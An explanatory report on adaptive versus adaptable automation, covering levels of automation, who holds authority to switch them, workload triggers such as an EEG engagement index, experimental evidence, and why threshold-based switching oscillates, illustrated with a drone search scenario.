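# Adaptive versus Adaptable Automation, and User-Controlled Transparency

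## What separates adaptive from adaptable automation?

Adaptive and adaptable automation both let the machine's share of a job change while a person is using it. The system makes the change in adaptive automation, while the operator makes it in adaptable automation. In static automation, by contrast, a designer fixes the division of work before the machine is used.

Static, adaptive and adaptable systems differ in who decides that the software should do a task, even when the software does it identically in all three. Suppose one operator supervises six drones as they search a hillside for a missing hiker. The operator has to look through the camera pictures, but either the operator or the software can plan the routes. In a static system, the designer decides in advance that the software plans the routes on every mission, busy or quiet. In an adaptive system, the operator starts out planning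 the routes, but when three drones report possible sightings at once, the software infers that the operator is overloaded and takes over the planning. In an adaptable system, the operator sees the same pile of pictures and presses a button to hand the planning to the software.

### The vocabulary, with the drones

The level of automation is the division of a task between person and machine, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale of levels in 1978. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives a simplified version, which in paraphrase runs:

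1. The person does everything, without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It cuts the list to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
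10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Drivers use several of these levels on any trip. *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations* (Prinzel, 2002) gives three examples: the gear lever, which the driver has to move; the radio presets, which narrow the choice of stations to a few buttons; and the antilock brakes, which calculate the pressure on each wheel without reporting it to the driver.

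A single level of automation for a whole system can mislead, because parts of a task can be automated to different degrees. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers set the level separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The search drones might take pictures without help, offer the operator a short list of likely sightings, and leave the decision to send a rescue team entirely to the operator.

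From here on, authority means the right to decide that the level changes. It is distinct from assignment, which is doing the task, and from responsibility, which is answering for the result. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) make the same distinction in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, though their "authority" is a little wider and covers any control over how a task gets done. Responsibility without authority is the combination to worry about. Suppose the software may take the routes and the operator may not take them back, yet the operator must later explain why no drone flew over the gully where the hiker was lying. Feigh and colleagues call this the authority–responsibility double bind, a term they borrow from David Woods.

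Workload is the mental demand of the tasks relative to what the operator can handle. It is low when six drones have nothing to report and very high when all six report at once. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) reviews evidence that overloaded operators miss things, and that idle operators start to just watch and then intervene poorly when the automation fails.

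In Mica Endsley's widely used model, situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. For the operator, that might be knowing that drone four has turned back, that its battery must be low, and that the eastern slope will therefore go unsearched. Reducing workload tends to reduce situation awareness. Handing more work to the drones frees the operator's attention, but Hussein and Abbass cite findings that people know less about what their robot teammates are doing as the robots' autonomy rises, even though they like the autonomy. Much of the case for changing levels during use rests on this trade-off, since a fixed level means accepting the same compromise in all conditions.

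Hussein and Abbass adopt a definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust can be too high or too low for what the machine can do, and Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the resulting behaviours misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation more than its abilities justify, as when the operator stops checking the pictures because the software has been right all morning. Hussein and Abbass mention a surprising case, an experiment on emergency evacuation in which participants followed a robot's directions even when it led them to the exit by a roundabout route. Disuse is leaving automation off where it would help, as when the operator plans every route by hand after one bad suggestion.

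### Where the two words come from, and how researchers disagree about them

People were changing the level of automation during use before the terms "adaptive" and "adaptable" existed, and in some places this is routine. Inagaki describes how airline pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation at takeoff, may hand vertical navigation to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in the cruise, and may take one back for the descent. A designer who had to allocate the two functions permanently could automate neither, either one, or both, and none of these four choices would be practical. In this report's terms, those pilots are using adaptable automation.

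Adaptive automation came from a different problem. Inagaki traces it to a 1974 US Air Force project at the University of Illinois that applied artificial intelligence to the cockpit. The investigators found cases where the pilot and the computer had each chosen a reasonable course of action, but the two conflicted. William Rouse later recalled that this made them ask why a task should belong strictly to one of them when either could do it acceptably. That question leads easily to the idea of letting the computer's share of the work vary with the situation.

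Feigh and colleagues credit the distinction between adaptive and adaptable to Oppermann's *Adaptive user support* (1994), a book on the ergonomics of software, although its subtitle uses "adaptable" for both kinds ("manually and automatically adaptable software"). Oppermann, Rashev and Kinshuk restate the definitions in *Adaptability and Adaptivity in Learning Systems*. A system is adaptable if the user can change its parameters, and adaptive if it changes by itself based on assumptions about what the user needs.

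Mark Scerbo drew the line differently in 2001. According to Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, he held that only the user initiates changes in an adaptable system, whereas both the user and the system can in a "truly adaptive" one. The drone software that takes over the routes is adaptive under Oppermann's definition whether or not the operator also has a button, but under Scerbo's the button is part of what makes it truly adaptive. Yet Bailey and colleagues used the narrower contrast of system against user in their experiment. The adaptive condition switched a task according to the participant's brain signals, and the adaptable one switched it when the participant pressed a key.

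Inagaki instead calls an allocation adaptive if it follows some rule for improving performance or safety or adjusting workload. In his example, pilots had prepared for an automatic landing, but strong winds forced them to use a runway without the equipment for one, so they had to fly the approach by hand. The allocation was dynamic because it changed, but it was not adaptive because no such rule prompted the change. Under this criterion, who holds authority is a further design question within adaptive automation, and experiments in which people themselves switch on the automation belong to the same literature.

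The disagreement affects how to read the evidence. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of 35 studies, introduces adaptive systems as those that shift control automatically and adaptable ones as those in which people initiate the change. Its inclusion criteria, however, define the "adaptive condition" as switching by the system *or* by the user. Johnson reports that such automation lowered workload by about half a standard deviation compared with static automation or manual control (Hedges' g of about 0.50, 95% CI 0.25 to 0.75). Taken at face value, this is evidence that being able to change the level of automation helps. It can't show that the system should make the change, because the pooled studies could use either kind of switching.

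Here, automation is adaptive if the system itself changes the automation's level or behaviour during use, and adaptable if the operator does. Where both can make changes, the best label is "mixed-initiative", the term Hussein and Abbass use, which also covers Scerbo's "truly adaptive" systems. Hussein and Abbass also give the standard complaint against each pure form, which is that adaptable automation adds the work of managing the automation to the operator's other tasks, while adaptive automation gives the machine the power to delegate.

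### Between the system deciding and the operator deciding

Most real designs fall between adaptive and adaptable automation. The easiest way to see the options is to apply the ten-level scale again, this time to the decision to change the level of automation rather than to route planning.

At level 4, the drone software only displays a message that it could take over the routes. At level 5, it prompts the operator and takes them over if the operator agrees, as in Johnson's example of a mixed-initiative prompt, "I can step in now, shall I?" At level 6, it displays a notice that it will take over the routes in ten seconds unless the operator cancels. At level 7, it takes them over and then notifies the operator. The software may end up planning the same routes in all four cases. Feigh and colleagues point out more generally that moving between management by permission (level 5) and management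 by exception (level 6) changes only who has the final say, not who does the task.

Inagaki puts the boundary of human authority between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the automation makes a change only if the operator approves it, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it. A veto is also a final say, but it only works if the operator is paying attention, and a takeover is often needed when the operator is looking elsewhere. His example of level 6 is a system on combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up when a collision with the ground is near and flies the manoeuvre itself if the pilot does not respond. Requiring consent would defeat the system's purpose, which is to cover for a pilot who cannot answer.

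These cases also show that initiating a change is different from authorising it, a distinction that definitions based on "initiation" tend to blur. At level 5, the system prompts the operator, who decides whether the change goes ahead. This is adaptable by the test of authority, though an author who asks only who initiated the change would call it adaptive. Oppermann and colleagues handle this with a five-step spectrum instead of two categories. The steps are, in order, changes the system makes without any user control, changes it announces in advance, changes the user chooses from features the system suggests, changes the user wants and the system carries out with supporting tools, and changes the user initiates without prompting from the system.

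People may care more about having the final say over a change than about initiating it. Oppermann (1994) redesigned a spreadsheet program over several rounds of evaluation and found that users accepted adaptations if they could control the timing and content. They did not need to initiate and perform the changes alone. This was a single office application, where errors are less dangerous than they are with drones, so the finding is at most a hint about the drones.

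Not everyone thinks the user should always have the final say. Oppermann and colleagues recommend user control for office software, including the right to reject any part of a proposed change and sole control over the records of one's own behaviour. For teaching software they recommend the reverse, because students often misjudge how well they have understood the material. The same argument applies wherever people who need help are less able to recognise that they need it, as may well be the case for an overloaded drone operator.

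### What changes: the work or the information

So far, the only change has been in who plans the routes. Feigh and colleagues object that earlier accounts mostly considered only this kind of change, and they distinguish four things that a system can alter during use. The first is function allocation, or who does a task. The second is task scheduling, which covers when a task gets done, how long it takes and what has priority, as when a phone goes silent because the calendar shows a meeting. The third is interaction, or how information passes between person and machine, for instance by sound instead of on a screen. The fourth is content, or what information appears and in how much detail, as when a car's map shows more streets at low speed and a wider view on the motorway.

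One system can make several of these kinds of change at once. Feigh and colleagues give the example of the Communications Scheduler, which manages the messages that reach soldiers. When it detects high workload, it takes over sorting the messages (function allocation), reorders them (scheduling), and lets the soldier fetch them when there is time instead of sending them automatically (interaction). Workload is the trigger here (the event or measurement that makes an adaptive system switch). They apply the same four categories to changes the operator makes, whether with a single switch or by calling a play, a named task template shared by the operator and the automation.

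The content category links automation to explanation. Bennett (1997), in *Dynamically Adaptive Interfaces*, applied the adaptive arrangement to information by studying displays that change in real time to anticipate what the user needs to know, without explicit input from the user. The information can be about the automation itself as well as the hillside. Information about what the automation is doing, why, and what result it predicts is called transparency.

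The usual way to divide transparency is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It adapts Endsley's three parts of situation awareness to what an operator needs to know about an automated agent. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and plan, for example that drone four is leaving the eastern slope for the stream. Level 2 is its reasoning, including its constraints, such as that lost hikers often follow water and the battery will not cover both areas. Level 3 is its predictions and their uncertainty, for example that it will finish the stream in twelve minutes, with perhaps a 60% chance of a clear view through the trees. These levels are kinds of information and are separate from the ten levels of automation, so a drone that flies entirely by itself can show all three or none.

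Somebody has to decide how much of this appears on the screen, and the candidates are the same as before.

| Who decides | The division of work changes | The information about the automation changes |
|---|---|---|
| The designer, in advance | Static automation: the software plans the routes on every mission | System-set transparency, fixed: every route comes with its reasons |
| The system, during use | Adaptive automation: the software takes over the routes when it infers overload | System-set transparency, varied: the software hides the reasons when it infers overload |
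| The operator, during use | Adaptable automation: the operator hands over the routes | Adaptable transparency: the operator opens the reasons for one route |

A design can use a different row of the table for each column. For example, the software might take over the routes by itself but let the operator decide whether to read why. The intermediate forms of authority also apply to explanations, since a system can offer one, or show one unless the operator dismisses it. An operator who loses control of the routes will probably notice, if only because the drones start going somewhere unexpected, but may have no sign that the software has hidden a reason. Feigh and colleagues insist that a system that changes content must still give users what they need to do the work, which is harder to guarantee when users cannot see what is missing.

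## How does an adaptive system decide when to help?

An adaptive system changes the level of automation when a trigger condition is met. Designers usually want the trigger to detect whether the operator has too much or too little to do. No instrument can measure this directly, so every trigger relies on a proxy, and much of the research on adaptive automation has looked for better ones.

### Why a fixed level causes trouble

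Static automation gives the operator the same help all day, even though the work comes in bursts. Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits, called automation "clumsy" if it reduces work when there is little to do and adds work when there is a lot. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, give the example of a late runway change, which forces a crew to reprogram the flight management computer in the last minutes of the descent. The drone operator could face a similar problem if the software plans every route through a quiet morning, and then the search area moves, all six drones report at once, and the operator has to type in new boundaries.

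In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski aim to keep the operator's workload within a suitable range, because operators do badly when idle as well as when overloaded. An adaptive system therefore has to both give and withdraw help.

Adaptive automation was proposed as a remedy for the harm that fixed automation was thought to do to people's performance. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reviewed the evidence of that harm for the US Navy and found it mixed. In a helicopter simulation by Bortolussi and Vidulich, pilots performed better and reported low workload when the automation held their altitude, but they reacted significantly more slowly to unexpected events while hovering. Fuld, Liu and Wickens found the opposite in a task of sorting customers into queues. Participants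 caught more wrong assignments when they believed a computer had made them than when they were making the assignments themselves. However, they always did the automated version second, with the same customers, so they may have had a second chance at the hard cases. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that the harm might be confined to continuous tracking tasks, such as steering.

Parasuraman and colleagues also argued, without relying on those experiments, that a fixed level of automation suited to the average pilot wastes the skills of a very good one.

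### From Rouse to the Pilot's Associate

William Rouse, who had worked on the 1974 cockpit project at the University of Illinois, soon began studying the question in simulation. By 1975, in *Human interaction with an intelligent computer in multi-task situations*, he was comparing static and dynamic allocation of tasks between a person and a computer when both had to detect and correct failures. *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems* (Rouse, Chu and colleagues, 1976), a NASA progress report, included a chapter on adaptive computer aiding. In 1977 Rouse described a scheme for allocating tasks according to the operator's moment-to-moment workload. For *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, Chu and Rouse built a simulated cockpit with a computer as back-up decision maker. They varied how often events arrived, how much flying the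 participant had to do and how available the computer was, each at three levels.

Rouse stated the case for adaptive aiding most fully in 1988, in a passage that Prinzel (2003) quotes in *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*. Rouse argued that help should increase when the person's performance would otherwise become unacceptable, and that the aid should become simpler to deal with as demands grow. The aid would quite likely have to start the change, since the person who needs help is by then too busy to arrange it. This is still the main argument for giving the system authority. De Greef and Arciszewski repeat it, saying that an overloaded operator would very likely neglect the extra job of switching.

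The argument is strongest for someone who is already overloaded and weaker for someone who can see the rush coming. Peter Hancock and Mark Chignell's 1988 model of workload, which Parasuraman and colleagues describe, treats people as quite good at anticipating a rush. Operators plan ahead, reorder their tasks and put some off. In the model, workload depends jointly on how far away the goal seems, how much time remains and how much effort it will take to reach the goal in that time. Twenty unexamined pictures are a light load for a drone operator with an hour of daylight left but a heavy one for an operator with two minutes.

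Hancock and Chignell's adaptive system would first estimate how far the operator's workload was above or below its best level. It would next identify which mental capacities were under strain, since an operator who can't look at another picture may still be able to listen to a radio report. It could then move subtasks between the person and the machine, restructure the task, or redefine it altogether.

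Rouse recalled that when his group first described adaptive automation to pilots in 1974 and 1975, their comments "ranged from thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found pilots positive but still conservative. When Parasuraman and colleagues set out the main ways of triggering adaptive automation in 1992, they acknowledged that most of the design advice rested on "armchair" analysis, and that nobody had yet demonstrated the approach reliably in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit.

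The most ambitious attempt at the time was the Pilot's Associate, a programme for fighter aircraft in which Lockheed took part. It used a model of the pilot to work out what help to offer. Its designers wanted the pilot to consent to the level of automation, both to preserve situation awareness and because they expected pilots to reject anything else. The system would act without consent only if waiting would have immediate and dire consequences. This is mostly level 5 on the scale of authority, so the best-known "adaptive" cockpit of its day left most of the authority with the pilot. Pilots also kept some of the work that adaptive aiding was supposed to remove, because they had to answer requests for consent.

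A later Army system, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, aids helicopter pilots according to the mission context. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that it passed both simulator and demanding in-flight tests. They also recommend copying its software that lets operators set the conditions for automation before the mission. Operators then keep a good deal of authority and exercise it at a quiet time.

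### Five kinds of trigger

Researchers usually sort triggers into critical events, operator performance, physiology, models of the operator, and hybrids of these.

A critical-event trigger responds to events in the mission and does not measure the person's state. The drone software might take over the routes whenever three drones report sightings within a minute. In a military example from Barnes and Grossman (1985), all of an aircraft's defences turn on when it begins a "pop-up" weapon delivery, a sudden climb to attack. Similarly, the commander of a ship with the US Navy's AEGIS air-defence system sets a few rules in advance. The system can then respond to an event, such as an enemy aircraft at a given range, by preparing a missile for the operator to fire or, in fully automatic mode, by activating the ship's defences without the operator.

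Parasuraman and colleagues point out that such a rule base is kept small so that the planner can understand what the rules will do. Even so, rules can interact unexpectedly in a complicated situation, and they cover only the events that someone thought of. The larger fault is that they trigger help whenever the event occurs, whether or not the operator is overloaded. An expert who could handle three sightings loses control of the routes anyway, while an exhausted operator struggling with two gets no help.

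Performance triggers respond to the person's results, such as errors, slow reactions or missed signals. Many experiments measure performance on a small secondary task, on the theory that it will suffer first when the main task absorbs the person's attention. Kaber and Riley (1999) triggered computer aid this way in a target-acquisition task and found that it improved performance on the main task.

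When a system decides to help by measuring performance, help arrives only after performance has dropped. Mark Scerbo called the approach "entirely reactive", as Prinzel notes, and Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo put the delay at tens of seconds to many minutes. Performance is also hard to measure outside the laboratory. De Greef and Arciszewski consider an artificial secondary task unfeasible in real operations, and a person who mainly supervises may press so few buttons that the main task yields hardly any data. The cause of a poor score can also be unclear. A drone operator may be missing sightings because there are too many of them, or because nothing happened for two hours and the operator's mind wandered.

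Physiological triggers use signals from the body, including pupil size, heart rate variability and the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. These signals have the great advantage of being available even when the operator is thinking hard without touching the controls. But Parasuraman and colleagues observe that the measurements are hard to interpret on their own. A reaction time of 200 milliseconds is clearly fast, whereas a brain response of 15 microvolts can't be interpreted without the details of the recording. Cockpit noise, cost and pilots' dislike of being monitored also make physiological triggers harder to use.

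Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo expect physiological measures to trigger help rapidly, while de Greef and Arciszewski object that the body responds to a rise in workload only after it has happened. Both can be right, since a physiological signal may be faster than a count of errors and still be late. De Greef and Arciszewski's more serious objection is that people can compensate for high workload by making an extra effort. Their bodies may then show high workload while they are doing the job well, in which case help is unnecessary and perhaps unwelcome.

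An adaptive system can use a model of the operator to help before anything goes wrong. In 1978 Walden and Rouse modeled the pilot as the single server in a queue. Events in the aircraft's subsystems waited their turn, but flying the aircraft went straight to the front whenever the error on the display grew large. In a hypothetical case, the drone operator needs 15 seconds per picture. If pictures arrive every 20 seconds, the operator is busy three-quarters of the time and keeps up. If they arrive every 12 seconds, five come in each minute but the operator can clear only four, so the backlog grows by one picture a minute. The software could take over the routes as soon as the arrival rate changed, before the operator had missed anything.

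Other models address which task to automate, or what the operator is trying to do. Christopher Wickens's multiple-resource theory holds that tasks interfere most when they draw on the same mental capacity, so two visual tasks interfere with each other more than a visual task and a spoken one. "Intent inferencing" models, such as Norman Geddes's, compare the pilot's actions with stored scripts, plans and goals to infer what the pilot intends.

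A model is only as good as its theory, though, and simple models treat everyone alike. The 15 seconds per picture will be wrong for some operators, and for all of them after a bad night's sleep. Some intent models also assume that people have no goals beyond those the task gives them. Combat is also harder to model because the enemy tries hard to be unpredictable.

Hybrid triggers combine several kinds of evidence so that one can correct another. De Greef and Arciszewski designed one for a ship's command centre, where the crew has to identify and deal with many "tracks", the radar and other sensor contacts around the ship. One part of the system estimates workload from the number and complexity of the tracks, combines this with evidence of the operator's performance, and shifts work to the machine when the operator seems overloaded. If a track is still unidentified when it comes within a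 set distance of the ship, a separate part steps in on that track alone, even if the operator has plenty of time and simply missed it.

This hybrid design distinguishes an operator who is too busy from one who has missed something, while most single triggers confuse the two. It still needs a rule, set in advance, for which signal counts more when they conflict, such as when the number of tracks is high but the operator is performing perfectly.

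### The EEG loop, step by step

The most fully developed physiological trigger began at NASA with Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995). It switches a tracking task between manual and automatic control according to an "engagement index" computed from the EEG. In the version Bailey and colleagues used, participants used a joystick to keep a green circle on a set of cross hairs while they also watched gauges and managed fuel tanks.

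1. Electrodes record the EEG at four scalp sites: Cz at the crown, Pz behind it on the midline, and P3 and P4 to the left and right of Pz. The computer samples each signal 200 times a second.
2. The computer takes 512 samples from each site, or 2.56 seconds of signal, and uses a Fourier transform to find how much power the signal has at each frequency. It throws out stretches with voltages so large that they probably come from something other than the brain, such as a blink.
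3. It adds up the power in three bands, namely theta (4 to 8 Hz), alpha (8 to 13 Hz) and beta (13 to 22 Hz), and expresses each as a percentage of the total. Beta tends to be stronger in people who are alert, and alpha and theta in people who are relaxed or drowsy.
4. It computes the index, 20 × beta / (alpha + theta), over a 20-second window. Every 2 seconds the window slides forward and the computer recalculates.
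5. It compares the index with the participant's own baseline, which is the average over a 20-minute practice session. Above the baseline, the software does the tracking. Below it, the participant does.

The system has a disengaged person do the tracking by hand, because the extra work should draw that person back in, and takes over the tracking when the person is highly engaged. Engineers call this negative feedback, and a thermostat uses it to turn on the heating when a room gets cold.

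Suppose a participant has a baseline of 7. At one moment the band powers are 20% beta, 20% alpha and 30% theta, with the remainder at other frequencies. Some minutes later they are 16% beta, 29% alpha and 35% theta. (All these numbers are invented.)

- First reading: 20 × 20 / (20 + 30) = 8.0. This is above 7, so the software does the tracking.
- Second reading: 20 × 16 / (29 + 35) = 5.0. This is below 7, so the participant has to take the joystick.

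The 20 in the formula doesn't affect the switching, since it multiplies the baseline as well. The length of the window matters a great deal. If the participant's brain activity jumped instantly from the first set of powers to the second, the window would at first contain mostly old signal. Assuming the computer averages the powers across the window, the index would be about 7.3 after four seconds and 6.9 after six, so the switch would come six seconds late. A shorter window would react sooner but would also respond to brief fluctuations. Because the switch is meant to change the person's engagement, the loop tends to switch back and forth between modes.

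Pope and colleagues compared candidate indices by running each under negative feedback and then under positive feedback, with the switching rule reversed. If an index tracks engagement, the loop should be stable under negative feedback and unstable under positive feedback. An index unrelated to engagement would behave much the same under both. Of the candidates they tried, beta / (alpha + theta) did best. *A Bio-Cybernetic System for Adaptive Automation* later reported that an index of this kind was also sensitive to increases in task load.

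This is decent evidence that the index changes with how involved people are in the task, but weaker evidence that a high index means someone needs help, because the loop also takes the tracking away from a participant who is absorbed and coping well. The index is also a single number, so it doesn't show which task is responsible. Even if the fuel tanks are causing the strain, the loop can only switch the tracking.

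### What the experiments found

Papers proposing an adaptive system far outnumber experiments that run one. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, searched four databases for aviation work from 2014 to 2023 and got 2,555 results. Removing duplicates and irrelevant papers left 133 articles. Most of these were reviews, design specifications or philosophical papers, and only 13 had applied adaptive automation.

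Hilburn and colleagues (1997) ran one of the more realistic tests, described by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo. Military air traffic controllers used a decision aid that calculated the best descent path for each aircraft. The aid was always on in the static condition, came on only when traffic density passed a threshold in the adaptive condition, and was available only in light traffic in a third. Pupil size and heart rate variability indicated a significant workload benefit when the aid came on for heavy traffic, compared with the other two conditions. The system used only a count of aircraft as its trigger, with no measurement of the controller, so the result supports well-timed help but doesn't show that the system has to monitor the controller's state.

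Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, studied the opposite danger, that people stop checking automation that usually works. In three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, participants did tracking and fuel management by hand while watching an automated engine-monitoring task for failures. In one adaptive group, everyone did the engine task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only those whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did so. A control group had the engine task automated throughout.

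All the groups were poor at detecting failures at first. After the ten minutes of manual work, the engine task was automated again, and both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures than before. The first adaptive group's schedule was fixed in advance, so its improvement, too, did not depend on measuring the individual. A designer could get that benefit by returning the task to everyone at a set time.

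Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment on supervising several unmanned vehicles that gives more support to individual triggers. Participants had to identify targets seen by an aircraft, reroute a ground vehicle around obstacles, answer messages, and notice when icons changed on a map. The icon task provided a running measure of situation awareness. Some participants worked manually, and some got automatic target recognition at a set point in the mission (the static condition). In the adaptive condition, target recognition came on only if a participant had noticed fewer than 50% of the icon changes. Participants also did easy and hard versions of the message task.

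Before automation could start, the number of changes people noticed didn't differ significantly between conditions. Afterwards, people noticed more changes with either kind of automation than under manual control, and more with adaptive automation than with static. Their answers to spoken questions about the situation showed the same pattern, and they reported lower workload with either kind of automation than without it. Everybody in the static condition had the aid, so the adaptive condition's advantage can't come simply from having more automation. It could come from giving the aid to the people who needed it, or from sparing the others an aid they didn't need. Because the simulated missions were far calmer than a battlefield, the authors caution that performance triggers may be too slow in real use.

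Freeman and colleagues (1999) found that people tracked better by hand with the EEG-based adaptive system, and Bailey and colleagues report that two later studies replicated this. But experiments of this kind usually compared negative feedback with positive feedback, the reverse rule, which gives people the tracking task when they are already highly engaged. Some of the difference may therefore be because positive feedback made performance worse.

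All these comparisons leave some doubt about why adaptive automation helps. An adaptive group has less work overall than a group using manual control, and it gets breaks, whether or not they come at good moments. Static automation is a better comparison for some purposes, but it involves no switching.

A yoked control group removes most of these differences. Each member is paired with someone in the adaptive group and receives the same switches at the same times, but the partner's state triggers them. Suppose one drone operator's EEG makes the software take over the routes at 10:04 and return them at 10:06. The yoked operator, flying the same mission, loses and regains the routes at the same times, regardless of their own EEG. Both operators get the same amount of automation and the same number of interruptions, and neither controls the switches. If the first operator does better, it is probably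 because the switches fitted that operator's own state. An ordinary control group can show that automation and switching together help, but it can't isolate the effect of the trigger.

Bailey and colleagues used this design with their EEG loop and found no significant difference in task performance or reported workload between participants in the adaptive group and their yoked partners. With 36 people divided between the two groups, they could easily have missed a small effect.

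Wilson and Russell (2007), in *Performance Enhancement in an Uninhabited Air Vehicle Task Using Psychophysiologically Determined Adaptive Aiding*, found a more favourable result with a similar kind of control. They trained a neural network to recognise high workload from each operator's physiological signals, and gave help when the network detected it. Operators performed better than they did with no help or with the same help at random times. The improvement was larger when the experimenters set the difficulty level that called for help separately for each operator instead of using the group average. This is some of the best evidence that timing help by physiological signals can improve performance beyond the effect of the help itself.

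Even a yoked or random control can give a biased estimate of the trigger's benefit. If everyone flies the same scripted mission, both partners in a yoked pair are busy at the same times, so switches timed for one will suit the other fairly well and the benefit will look too small. Badly timed switches can also harm performance, for example by taking over the routes just as the operator has worked out where to send a drone, and this makes the benefit look too large. Adding a group with no switching would help to show which bias had occurred.

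## Why does automatic switching surprise, oscillate and cause mode confusion?

Even well-timed help from an adaptive system can leave the operator worse off, because each switch takes attention and changes what the operator has to know. Critics and supporters of adaptive automation mostly agree on this, but disagree about how large the burden is and whether better design can remove it.

In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) concluded that automation that changes during use generally improves task performance. They count changes that the operator commands as adaptive, so part of this improvement comes from adaptable automation. Their review also helps separate the objections to automatic switching that experiments support from those that rest on analogy with older cockpit systems.

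### Predicting the switch as well as the automation

An operator using static software has to predict what will happen during the search and how the software will respond. With an adaptive system, the operator must also predict whether they or the software will be planning the routes a minute from now. The drone operator can see three sighting reports arrive, but cannot see a change in their own brain signals. A switch triggered by the EEG may therefore seem to happen for no reason, even if the software follows its rule perfectly.

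In 1994, Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, and David Woods raised concerns about adaptive automation in aviation. They argued that designers had built conventional automation around what the technology could do, which left pilots less involved in flying and less aware of the situation. Adaptive automation could reduce awareness further by making changes that pilots had not requested and might not foresee. It would also take decisions about who does what away from the pilot responsible for the flight. Prinzel quotes them calling it "a potentially serious threat" to the authority pilots need to meet their responsibility for safety.

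The criticism in the quoted passage is limited to adaptive automation as it existed in 1994. Better sensors and models might well resolve the concern about predictability, but not the one about authority, because even with perfect timing the system would still be taking control from the operator.

Billings and Woods were extrapolating, because hardly any adaptive systems were in service to observe. Prinzel takes their concerns seriously but doesn't see them as a reason to stop the research. He points out that many of the same issues came up around 1980, when Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry wrote about ordinary cockpit automation.

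There is some direct but mild evidence that automatic switching surprises users. O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2013 experiment by Li and colleagues in which students moved a simulated robot arm with the help of automation. The automation changed sometimes when the participant commanded it and sometimes when the participant's performance changed. Participants said that the changes triggered by performance were occasionally unexpected and confused them. This evidence comes from participants' comments, not from a count of errors.

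One possible remedy is to make the trigger better match operators' own sense of when they need help. According to the same review, Miller, Miller and Calhoun tried this in 2014 with people supervising three simulated drones. The software adjusted how much it helped with image analysis based on a score for the participant's performance on several tasks. One version of the score counted all the tasks equally, and the other weighted them by priority and frequency. Participants preferred the weighted version and found its changes less disruptive, but neither their performance nor their reported workload differed significantly between the two.

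Another way to make switching less surprising is to use a rule simple enough to memorise, such as "the software takes over the routes when three drones report within a minute". The operator can foresee the switch more easily, but it doesn't depend on how well they are coping. A trigger that follows the operator's state more closely will often be harder for them to predict. Software menus that rearrange themselves create a similar problem on a smaller scale.

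### Why the aid keeps switching on and off

Effective help reduces the workload that triggered it. If the software then withdraws the help, the workload returns, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

Suppose the drone software estimates the operator's workload on a scale from 0 to 100 and checks it once a minute. During a steady rush of sightings, workload would settle at 80 if the operator planned the routes and at 40 if the software did. It doesn't jump to the new level at once, but moves halfway there each minute. (All the numbers are invented.)

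With a single threshold, the software takes the routes whenever workload is above 60 and returns them whenever it is below 60. If workload starts at 70, the software takes the routes. A minute later workload has fallen halfway from 70 to 40, reaching 55, so the software returns them. Workload then rises halfway from 55 to 80, reaching 67.5, and the software takes the routes again.

A designer might try to stop this by using two thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis. The aid comes on above 75, goes off below 45, and stays as it was in between. In the table, "on" means that the software is handling the routes after that minute's check. The two-threshold system starts with the aid off.

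| Minute | Single threshold at 60 | On above 75, off below 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70, on | 70, off |
| 1 | 55, off | 75, off |
| 2 | 67.5, on | 77.5, on |
| 3 | 53.75, off | 58.75, on |
| 4 | 66.9, on | 49.4, on |
| 5 | 53.4, off | 44.7, off |
| 6 | 66.7, on | 62.3, off |
| 7 | 53.4, off | 71.2, off |
| 8 | 66.7, on | 75.6, on |

The aid switches every minute with the single threshold and about every three minutes with two thresholds. The switching never ends in either case, even though the rush is steady.

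The aid switches every three minutes because the gap between workload and the level it is moving toward halves each minute. When the aid comes on, workload is a little over 35 points above its aided level of 40, and it has to get within 5 points of that level before the aid goes off. Halving 35 three times gives about 4.4. Workload takes just as long to rise again, because 45 is 35 points below the unaided level of 80 and 75 is 5 points below it. Moving the thresholds out to 79 and 41 would lengthen the interval only to six minutes, and the operator would have to be almost fully overloaded before any help came.

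The cycle continues as long as the aided level lies below the off-threshold and the unaided level lies above the on-threshold. Neither state can then last, because each one leads to the condition for leaving it. To keep the aid on through the rush, the designer has to set the off-threshold at 40 or lower, so that aided workload never falls below it. (An on-threshold of 80 or more would also end the cycle, but only because the aid would never come on.)

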